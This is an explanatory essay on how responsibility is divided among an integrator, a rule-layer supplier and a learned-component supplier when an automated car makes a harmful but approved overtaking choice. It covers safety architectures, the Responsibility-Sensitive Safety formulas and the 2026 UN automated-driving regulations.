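# Who answers when a learned AI component makes a harmful choice among options a rule layer approved

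## The problem: one part approves, another part chooses

Many automated systems split a decision between two kinds of software. One part applies rules written by people to approve, reject or limit the possible actions. The other part, which learned from data, proposes actions or picks among those that remain. Engineers call the combination a hybrid pipeline. Many self-driving cars have one, and so do chatbots in which a classifier (a model that labels text as, say, allowed or harmful) screens what a language model writes. When such a system hurts someone, the people behind each part can blame the other part. Allocating responsibility means working out who should have prevented the harm, who must explain it and who must pay. Law and practice on this question are most developed in automated driving.

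In this example, a car with an automated driving system (ADS) comes up behind a cyclist on a town street. An ADS is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Its planner, the software that works out possible paths for the next few seconds, generates six manoeuvres. The rule layer, which applies the explicit rules, rejects two and approves four. Those four are the option set, meaning the actions open to the car at that moment. One is to stay behind the bicycle, as a careful driver would. The learned component, the part trained on data, picks another of the four, an overtake that leaves a gap of exactly 1.5 metres, the legal minimum. The cyclist swerves round a pothole and the car hits the cyclist.

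Company R wrote the rule layer, and Company L trained the component that made the choice. Company M combined the two and sold the finished car, so M is the integrator and R and L are its component suppliers. The damage comes to €900,000.

This story could happen with every part working correctly. The 1.5-metre figure is real. *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO) § 5 Überholen*, part of Germany's road traffic regulations, requires at least that much space when a motor vehicle overtakes a cyclist in a built-up area, and at least 2 metres elsewhere. It also forbids overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear. A programmer can turn the first rule into a comparison of two numbers, but the second calls for judgement, the kind people use when they see a bicycle heading for a pothole. In Britain, the Highway Code's chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* warns that cyclists may suddenly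 need to avoid uneven surfaces, and tells drivers to give them plenty of room.

### Written rules and learned choices

R's engineers can state in advance what their layer does. Anyone can test it with gaps of 1.49 and 1.50 metres, and when the layer rejects a manoeuvre, the log can show which rule applied. But the rules are incomplete. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to translate legal provisions into constraints that a machine can check, and explains that this is hard because whether a provision applies depends on the situation, the country and sometimes the city. Most research so far covers only a subset of traffic rules, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), and unusual combinations of events can expose gaps in a system that works well in the scenarios its designers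 planned for.

L's engineers supplied data and a training objective instead of writing rules about potholes or cyclists. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) explain that designers always intend more than they manage to write down, and that nobody can write a complete specification for a city street, where traffic is varied and keeps changing. Learning spares engineers from spelling out what the car should do in each case, but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended, even though learned functions do not give clear-cut answers. Burton and colleagues imagine a vision system that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, the rating is 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign. The process behind such a switch is hard to decipher.

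This is especially awkward when different companies supply the parts. Engineers often follow the V-model, in which they break the requirements for a whole system down into requirements for each component, then check the components and finally the assembled product. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out that vendors along the chain depend on precise specifications, and cites the safety engineer Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. M can give R a specification that includes the number 1.5, but it is much less clear what M should give L. "Choose as a careful driver would" fairly describes what M wants, but nobody can run it as a test.

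Designers combine rules with learned planners mostly because written rules cope badly with situations nobody foresaw, while learned planners adapt better but occasionally do something dangerous. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) joined a rule-based planner to a largely learned one and tested the combination in 1,118 simulated traffic scenarios. A verifier discards any proposed path, from either planner, on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. A formula then scores the surviving paths, and the car takes the best one or makes an emergency stop if none survives. Each planner on its own, with its original safety check, had 25 at-fault collisions. The combined system had 16, and without the verifier it had 40.

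The safety gain came from the verifier, since either planner alone did about as well (15 and 17 collisions) once it had the same verifier and stronger emergency brake. Adding the second planner improved the driving. On a separate test of unusual situations, such as construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians, the combined system scored 54 out of 100, against 44 for the better of the two planners.

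The verifier in *Mosaic* forecasts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction. A check built this way would approve the overtake in the example, because it would forecast that the bicycle rides straight over the pothole. Le Large and colleagues attributed four of the 16 remaining collisions to the limits of this forecast and to noise in perception. They attributed ten to flaws in the benchmark that no planner could have avoided, and two to errors in assigning fault.

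The scoring formula shows how a choice can go wrong after the check. Once a path clears the safety terms, its score is largely a weighted average of 7 parts time to collision, 5 parts progress and 2 parts comfort. Suppose that staying behind the cyclist and overtaking both get full marks for time to collision and comfort, since the forecast contains no swerve, and that staying behind gets 0.4 for progress while overtaking gets 1. Staying behind then scores 11/14, or about 0.79, and overtaking scores 1, so the car overtakes. People wrote the formula in *Mosaic*, so anyone can use it to see why overtaking won. In M's car, the learned part makes the choice, and whatever plays the role of those weights is somewhere in its trained parameters.

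Waymo, the robotaxi company, also pairs a generator with a checker. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company says it uses the layer because a single network running from camera pixels to steering commands is too hard to understand. But competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports, and Waymo has a commercial interest in defending an approach it has worked on for more than 15 years. Waymo also describes its checking layer as AI-based, so the line between the rule layer and the learned component is less clear in some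 real cars than in the cyclist example.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a ship's captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to a duty and the second to a cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems and distinguishes four senses.

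The broadest sense of responsibility is having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, and suggest a test from legal theory that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. R's approval passes, because the overtake would not have been an option if the rule layer had required 2.5 metres. L's choice passes too, because the car could have stayed behind the bicycle. The pothole, the swerve and M's decision to sell a car with these two parts in it also pass. All three companies are therefore responsible in this sense, which is of little help to the cyclist.

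Who had the task is a separate question. Suppose M asked R to enforce the numerical limits in the traffic code, and asked L to pick the quickest comfortable option from whatever R's layer approved. Both suppliers did what M asked, but M asked neither to allow for a swerve. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) proposes that engineers look for such gaps before an accident, by mapping who holds which safety task and searching for tasks that nobody holds, that two parties both hold, or that one party never communicated to another. There is a decent argument that an unassigned task like this one belongs to M, which wrote both requests. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, says that model developers should document what their models can and cannot do, and that integrators should validate the interfaces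 and operating limits. It adds that these engineering duties do not by themselves determine legal liability.

Liability, the third sense, means owing compensation or a penalty, and it depends on the law that applies. Under the common-law tort of negligence, the cyclist would have to show that a company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covered. Strict product liability instead requires a defect in the product (roughly, a lack of the safety that people may expect), whether or not anyone was careless. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for another's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while Ryan and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, observe that a party can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the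 harm. Both statements can be true if somebody must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party that pays. M could owe the cyclist the whole €900,000 even though it wrote neither the rule nor the chooser. The software itself cannot owe anything, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

The fourth sense has two stages, owing an explanation and deserving blame. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, separates them with an example. Suppose I tell you that I drove into your parked car and badly damaged it. You would not blame me straight away, but you would expect me to explain, and could fairly criticise me if I walked off without doing so. Once I explain, you may blame me if I was not paying attention, but not if I steered into your car to avoid a small boy in the road. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, goes further and treats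 the ability to explain oneself as the basic kind of responsibility, which he thinks Hart undervalued.

R owes an explanation for approving a clearance of only 1.5 metres next to a pothole, and may have a good one, because the number comes from the statute and M asked for it. L also owes an explanation but may be unable to give a full one, because its own engineers may not be able to reconstruct why the component preferred the overtake. Blame requires more than owing an explanation. Under the conditions that Porter and colleagues set out, a party is to blame only if it caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a standard of care. If a manager at M had read a test report about near misses with swerving cyclists and released the car anyway, much of the blame would belong at M, even if R and L had done everything M asked of them. When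 nobody meets the conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

In a real case, these senses have already applied to different parties. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures, so one person carried all the criminal liability for a death that several parties had helped to cause. Porter and colleagues use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", in which the nearest human absorbs liability because that person is the easiest to pursue. They also describe the reverse, in which companies use the complexity of their system to avoid liability. M's car has no safety driver to absorb liability, and its complex system is divided between two suppliers.

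### Three first answers

Approving an option is different from recommending it, and R's layer also approved the option a careful driver would have taken. Blaming R is still a natural answer, because its layer existed to keep dangerous manoeuvres out and it let one through. But if R had to answer for every bad choice among lawful options, its safest course would be to approve very little. The 2025 survey of legal and logical rules warns that overly strict vehicles risk disrupting traffic or being exploited by aggressive drivers.

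One could instead blame L, whose component chose the manoeuvre over a better option. L can reply that it trained the component to choose from a list R had already vetted, on the understanding that everything on the list was safe. Whether that assumption was reasonable depends on what "approved" meant between the companies, since R may have meant only that the manoeuvre was legal.

The cyclist's lawyer will probably prefer M, because the cyclist never dealt with R or L, and M put a single product on the road under its own name. But M may have bought both components as sealed units, with no access to R's source code or L's training data. In that case, holding only M liable leaves the whole €900,000 with the company least able to see how the choice was made.

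## Mapping the pipeline: what each layer decides and promises

M can settle what "approved" means before the car goes on sale, by mapping the pipeline. For each component, M's engineers write down who supplies it, what goes in and what the component leaves undecided. They also record an assumption, meaning what has to be true for the component to work, and a guarantee, meaning what the supplier promises when the assumption holds. Suppose M built the planner itself, along with the perception software that turns sensor signals into positions and speeds. The map of the car that hit the cyclist would look like this:

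| Component and supplier | Input | Assumption | Guarantee | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (M) | Camera, radar and lidar signals | The sensors are clean and working | Positions and speeds are right to within a stated error | What each road user will do next |
| Planner (M) | Positions and speeds | The positions and speeds are right | The car can physically drive all six paths | Whether any path is lawful or sensible |
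| Rule layer (R) | Six paths, positions and speeds | The positions are right and the cyclist rides straight on | No approved path breaks a coded limit | Which approved path is best |
| Learned component (L) | Four approved paths and the scene | Every approved path is safe | The pick is the quickest comfortable path on the list | Whether the list is good enough |

The engineers then take each assumption and look for a guarantee higher up the table that covers it. L assumes that every path on the list is safe, but R guarantees only that no path breaks a coded limit. R assumes that the cyclist will ride straight on, and no guarantee covers that. The engineers can find both gaps on paper, without a test drive.

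L's guarantee is the hardest entry to write, because nobody can fully specify careful driving in advance. *When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, suggests a way round this by sorting driving tasks according to how well people can specify the right behaviour beforehand and how well they can measure the result. Stopping at a stop sign is easy to specify, while merging is hard to specify but easier to judge by its outcome. M could therefore hold R to a behaviour (reject any gap under 1.5 metres) and L to an outcome, such as a maximum number of near misses in 100,000 simulated overtakes with swerving cyclists. L could test against that maximum, but only for the kinds of swerve included in the simulation.

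### How designers arrange the layers

In M's car, the rules first narrow the options to an approved list, and the learned component makes the final choice from it. Nothing checks L's pick, because every option on the list has already passed the rules.

Many designers prefer the opposite order, called doer/checker, in which a learned "doer" proposes a path and a separate "checker" accepts or vetoes it. This lets engineers concentrate their proof on the checker. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a checker enforcing a safety envelope could keep a car safe even if nobody has fully validated the rest of its software. The checker's supplier then carries most of the burden of proving safety, and somebody still has to decide what the car does after a veto.

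The Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for upgrading control software in a running system, handles the veto by adding a second, much simpler controller. The complex controller normally drives. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller while it can still bring the system to safety. Timing matters because a fallback that can only brake would have helped the cyclist two seconds before the overtake but done little once the car was alongside.

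Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a related scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary produces an answer, such as where the lane runs, the guardian judges whether that answer is valid, and the fallback supplies its own answer if the guardian rejects the first. A majority vote among three sensors can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but Mobileye points out that the shape of a lane is not that kind of question. The scheme gives a wrong answer only if at least two of its three parts fail. If each part fails with a probability of at most ε, the scheme's failure probability is on the order of ε², but only if the failures are independent.

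A rulebook ranks the rules instead of treating each one as a veto. The order might be "hit nobody", "keep 1.5 metres from cyclists", "stay in lane", then "make progress". The software compares two paths on the highest rule first and moves down only when they tie, so the car may cross a lane line to avoid hitting someone. In the cyclist case, if the forecast contains no swerve, staying behind and overtaking tie on the first two rules. If the overtake also fits within the lane, they tie on the third, and the car overtakes because that makes more progress. A rule about leaving room for a swerve, ranked above progress, would reverse the result. Whoever wrote the ranking can answer for it because it is a written decision.

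Another doer/checker arrangement uses a single large end-to-end model as the doer and a separate validation layer as the checker. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, grants that guardrails make such a model safer but argues that its decisions remain hard to inspect and validate. GM's alternative keeps the end-to-end training but adds readable intermediate outputs, such as maps and the tracks of other road users. Guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins then act directly on the paths. Agarwal expects this structure to make it clearer, after a failure, which part went wrong.

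Other leading developers describe similar combinations:

- Waymo calls the AI-based layer that checks its planner's paths independent, and says it draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).
- Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes specialised learned modules alongside a written safety model, on the grounds that core safety principles do not need to be learned.
- NVIDIA offers carmakers two stacks side by side, a safety-certified one for perception and planning and an end-to-end one that runs its Alpamayo model. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that independent safety checks accompany Alpamayo.

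These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they give few details about what happens when the parts disagree. But Waymo and GM both place a check after the learned planner, and M's car has no check there. Waymo describes building both the driver and the checker itself, whereas Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA has worked with Mercedes-Benz, so a map of their system would need at least two names in the supplier column.

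### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can evaluate. A well-known one is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to turn the duty of care in tort law into mathematics. They accept that no car can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes one. They formalise five common-sense rules: do not run into the vehicle ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

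The first of these rules becomes a minimum following distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The response time $\rho$ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is its maximum possible acceleration during that delay. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign after the bracket means that any negative result is replaced with zero.

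The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous under RSS. The rear car must then make the "proper response" by braking at 4 m/s² or more from the end of the response time until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². If there is a crash, a human or robotic driver who departed from the proper response is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone makes the proper response and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions.

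Who is to blame also depends on the assumptions. Suppose the rear car has been following steadily at 42 metres when the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and stops after 20 metres. The rear car accelerates for half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 65.4 metres to stop but has only 62, so it hits the front car at about 5 m/s. With $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ set at 8, the rear car kept a safe distance and reacted properly, and the front car is responsible because it braked harder than allowed. Raising the value to 10 increases the minimum distance to 45.4 metres. The front car's braking is then acceptable, and the rear car is responsible for the same crash because it held its speed at a dangerous distance when it should have been braking.

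No value is correct for all purposes, because a larger one covers harder braking by the vehicle ahead but makes the car drive more cautiously. With an infinite value, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and, in this example, stay 65.4 metres behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. Germany has set one, according to the engineers' association IEEE (2022). Its rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Mobileye's more recent safety paper seems to give the developer a larger role. According to the summary in AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the system's provider discloses where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. A supplier that used the regulator's number can defend itself better after a crash than one that picked the number itself.

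RSS also has a sideways version of the formula that applies to the cyclist. Suppose the rule layer allows for a cyclist who accelerates sideways for one second and then straightens out at the same rate. The cyclist moves 1 metre sideways at 1 m/s² and 2 metres at 2 m/s². If we ignore the car's own drift and the small margin that the full formula adds, a gap of 1.5 metres is safe under the first assumption but unsafe under the second. If the cyclist swerves at 2 m/s², the cyclist is at fault under RSS when the car is set to 1 m/s², but the car is at fault when it is set to 2 m/s².

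IEEE's standard 2846 covers assumptions like these by listing the quantities that developers must consider in a set of traffic situations. For a car driving next to a cyclist, IEEE's overview names the cyclist's maximum sideways speed, maximum sideways acceleration and response time. It gives these limits as symbols without numbers, and a companion document (IEEE, 2024) offers methods for choosing the values. M could comply with the standard and still have to justify its figure for swerving cyclists. The standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the working group's page (IEEE, *WG*).

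### Objections to the formula, and replies

Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, raise the most practical objection, which is that the proof needs numbers no car can determine exactly. Better tyres can shorten the front car's stopping distance, while worn brakes, ice, a downhill slope or a bend can lengthen the rear car's. Few people would want to use a car that allowed for the worst combination everywhere.

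They also found crashes that the original formula misses. It compares where the two cars stop, which can go wrong when the rear car has better brakes. If the braking values in the example above are swapped, so that the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car closes by 0.75 metres during its response time and by another 1.1 metres before the two speeds match, so the cars collide while both are still moving if the initial gap is below about 1.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected equation for such cases.

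To handle the unknown numbers, they propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry level road or icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has recognised which set it is in. I think this is an improvement for drivers, but it complicates matters for lawyers because some of the responsibility moves from the author of the formula to the supplier of the perception system.

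Other critics questioned the reasoning. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye stated its rules in equations of motion rather than formal logic, so nobody could derive what the rules imply, and offers a logical version. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the model and finds that two cars may then calculate different times for the start of the danger, the point from which RSS judges their behaviour. The strongest reply is *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which gives a computer-checked proof that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide. The proof settles much of the doubt about the logic, but it cannot show that 8 m/s² was the right value to use.

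George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, object that RSS bases responsibility on departure from a rule, not on what caused the crash. They measure how much one party's action reduces the other's collision-free options, compared with the action people would normally expect. If the cyclist would have had 100 equally weighted safe movements with the car behind and has 70 with the car alongside, the car scores 0.3. Unlike RSS, this measure captures how the overtake took away the cyclist's room to avoid the pothole. But somebody must still choose the expected action, and George and colleagues suggest RSS as one possible source.

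A more modest remedy is to try several standards. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the other vehicle's path fixed and replaces the tested car's reaction with that of three reference drivers in turn, one of them based on RSS. When all three lead to the same conclusion, it does not depend on one model's assumptions.

Even a perfect version of RSS would only divide blame between road users. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued for a formal model of blame because liability would fall on technology suppliers and carmakers rather than passengers. RSS can establish that M's car was at fault, but it provides no way to divide that fault among M, R and L.

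### Five failures and who answers first

Mobileye separates failures of perception from failures of driving policy, the part that decides what to do next. With three companies involved, driving-policy failures need to be divided further. The map makes this possible and identifies who should answer first for each kind of failure. This is only a presumption, which evidence can overturn, and courts apply their own tests.

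R answers first when its layer approves an unsafe option that its guarantee should have excluded, such as an overtake with a measured gap of 1.3 metres or a following distance that R calculated with the uncorrected formula. If R's code correctly applied a limit that M had specified too low, M answers instead.

L answers first when the approved list included a better option and L's component picked one that a careful driver would refuse. Traffic codes leave plenty of room for such choices. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, who translated the junction rules of Britain's Highway Code into logic, distinguish the "MUST" rules, which rest directly on legislation, from advice about what a good driver should do, with phrases such as "take extra care" that people understand and software may not. A rule layer that covers only the "MUST" rules leaves the advice to whoever chooses among the approved options.

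Sometimes the approved set contains no safe option, and then L has little to explain, because its component could choose only from that set. Suppose a cyclist falls and the car can avoid them only by crossing a solid line. If the planner never generated that path, M answers first. If the planner generated it and R's layer rejected it for crossing the line, R answers first, unless M had asked for an absolute ban. Di and colleagues recognise that a car may have to break a traffic law to avoid a crash. To tell these two cases apart, M needs to log rejected paths as well as approved ones.

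The same perception error can also mislead both layers. If the software places the bicycle half a metre too far to the right, R's layer measures a generous gap and L's component rates overtaking as easy. M answers first, because it chose to feed both layers from one source and neither supplier could change that. If M uses a perception supplier, that supplier answers for errors larger than the limit it promised. Current designs carry this risk. In GM's, the planner and the guardrails can both use the same perception outputs. Waymo describes a single model component that generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them, which makes it unclear how independent the validation layer is from that model's errors.

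Finally, an assumption can fail where two layers connect, even when every component meets its own guarantee. R's formula might use a response time of 0.5 s, while M's sensors, computers and brakes together take 0.8 s. At 20 m/s the true minimum distance is then about 50 metres instead of 40.4, and R's layer will approve gaps almost 10 metres too short. M answers first here too, since it is the only company that sees both sides of the connection.

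On this map, M answers first for the cyclist's accident, because the accident came from a mismatch between what L assumed and what R promised. L's choice can look like the cause, since staying behind was on the list and a careful driver would have done that. L would answer first if M had asked it to allow for swerving cyclists, or if L had known what R's approval meant and had said nothing.

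## Who answers to vehicle regulators under the UN rules

M, R and L can use the map to settle among themselves who answers first, but a vehicle regulator will deal mainly with M. Under the UN rules for automated driving, the manufacturer has to show that the whole ADS is safe, including R's layer, L's component and the software M built itself.

The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Governments outside Europe also take part, including those of the United States, China and Japan, according to the law firm Sidley's guide to the new rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A working party called GRVA prepares the texts on automated vehicles. Industry also helps write them, and CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, credits its own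 experts with part of the drafting in *Shaping the standard* (2026).

### Two treaties

Under a 1958 treaty, the forum adopts UN Regulations for countries that use type approval, where an authority must certify a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) names the EU, Japan and South Korea as examples. These countries recognise one another's approvals. If the German authority approves M's car, M can sell it in Japan without a second approval, even if the German assessment was weak.

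The newest regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities. While GRVA was drafting it, Switzerland asked whether an authority that merely receives another country's approval would have to meet these requirements. The United Kingdom replied that only the authority granting the approval would, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rule-making.

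UN Regulations are binding, but under the treaty terms in a United Nations (2026) notice, a new regulation does not take effect for a country that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply it. The EU includes UN Regulations in its own type-approval law, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

A 1998 treaty produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) instead. Its parties include the United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to the 1958 Agreement. A GTR has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law, and Sidley notes that governments may keep or adopt stricter rules. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so M would not need an authority's certificate before selling its car there.

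### From lane keeping to the whole driving task

The Star's *UN* (2024) explains the levels engineers use to rank automation. At Level 2, the driver has to keep watching the traffic. At Level 3, the system drives, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to intervene quickly, at least within limited areas.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that steers and controls speed for long periods without further driver commands. The introduction to the UNECE text calls the regulation the "first regulatory step" for an automated driving system and describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The system must also avoid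 a collision when it can do so safely without causing another, a requirement close to the last of the five RSS rules.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate while a person continues to drive. Governments planned for it to take effect in September 2024, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, "the responsibility remains with the driver" because these systems do not completely take over the driving task.

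The category M chooses could therefore change who answers for the overtake. Suppose M sold the same planner, rule layer and learned component as driver assistance. L's component could pick the same overtake, but the person at the wheel would have to notice the pothole and hold the car back. A driver who failed to do so could become the liability sink for the software's choice. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the newest UN framework does not cover assisted driving, and CLEPA singles out the boundary between the two categories as needing pragmatism.

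### Where the 2026 texts stand

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR 26 under the 1998 Agreement. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task, at Level 3 and above. They apply the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General, who administers the treaty, sent it to the member countries as a draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027, it will count as adopted and take effect on the date of adoption. No authority could therefore approve M's car under it in early December 2026.

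News reports gave different dates for when the rules would take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which fits the treaty notice. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the framework was expected to take effect in roughly one month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185. Sandhu and colleagues apply the one-month delay only to GTR 26, counting from the formal notification of the treaty's members.

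What happens next depends on the country:

- The EU will probably soon make compliance with Regulation 185 a condition for selling cars at Level 3 or above, according to Sandhu and colleagues.
- China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on GTR 26 and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports.
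- Canada consulted the public until 1 May 2026, and Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems* asked whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the GTR misses.
- The United States will "almost certainly" not write GTR 26 into its regulations, in Sidley's view. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the GTR is much looser than that. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance instead. Possible chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

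### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of cars in use. The authority therefore spends much of its effort examining M's reasoning and organisation.

The central standard is a "competent and careful human driver". Within its stated operating conditions, the ADS must be at least as safe as that driver, obey traffic law and pose no unreasonable risk. The January 2026 draft, which Sidley quotes, also provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements.

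Because the standard applies to what the car does, it covers the choice among lawful options. If a careful driver would have stayed behind the bicycle, M cannot meet the standard just by showing that R's layer measured 1.5 metres correctly.

Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in how they apply the careful-driver standard. A drafting paper for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral comparison. Manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver, check it against expected behaviour, or combine approaches, and no approach has priority. They should explain how they use the comparison and how they allow for national differences.

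This freedom could decide the cyclist's case. In the harsher swerve from the RSS example, at 2 m/s², the cyclist crosses the 1.5-metre gap in about 1.3 seconds. Suppose M starts comparing the car with a reference driver when the swerve begins, and the reference driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. That driver hits the cyclist too, so M's car passes. If M starts the comparison when the car decides to overtake, the reference driver, being careful, stays behind the bicycle and M's car fails. The authority needs to ask when M's comparison started.

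M must also run a safety management system, a set of audited processes covering development, production and use on the road. Sidley's account of the draft includes internal and external independent audits. An auditor could ask who reads a test report about near misses with swerving cyclists, what M does with it, and who can stop a release. The safety case sets out M's claims about the ADS, with arguments and evidence for each.

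The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and M has to show that its simulations are credible. A late change to GTR 26 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the bicycles in M's simulator always ride straight on, M would have to record that limitation. R makes the same assumption in its rule layer, so a careful reader of the file might notice that nobody had tested a swerve. This omission is harder to excuse because an annex to the draft Regulation 185 lists cyclist behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and animals, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

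After the sale, M must monitor its cars and report to the authorities. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the permitted conditions among the events to report. M must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. To explain why its car overtook the cyclist, M will probably need help from both suppliers within those 30 days, and a supplier that fears a claim may be slow to help.

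Regulators could use near misses to spot danger before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two simple measures on SHRP2, a set of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both scores are good for such crude measures. But distance to the vehicle ahead would not reveal a habit of passing cyclists too closely, so M would also need to measure sideways distance.

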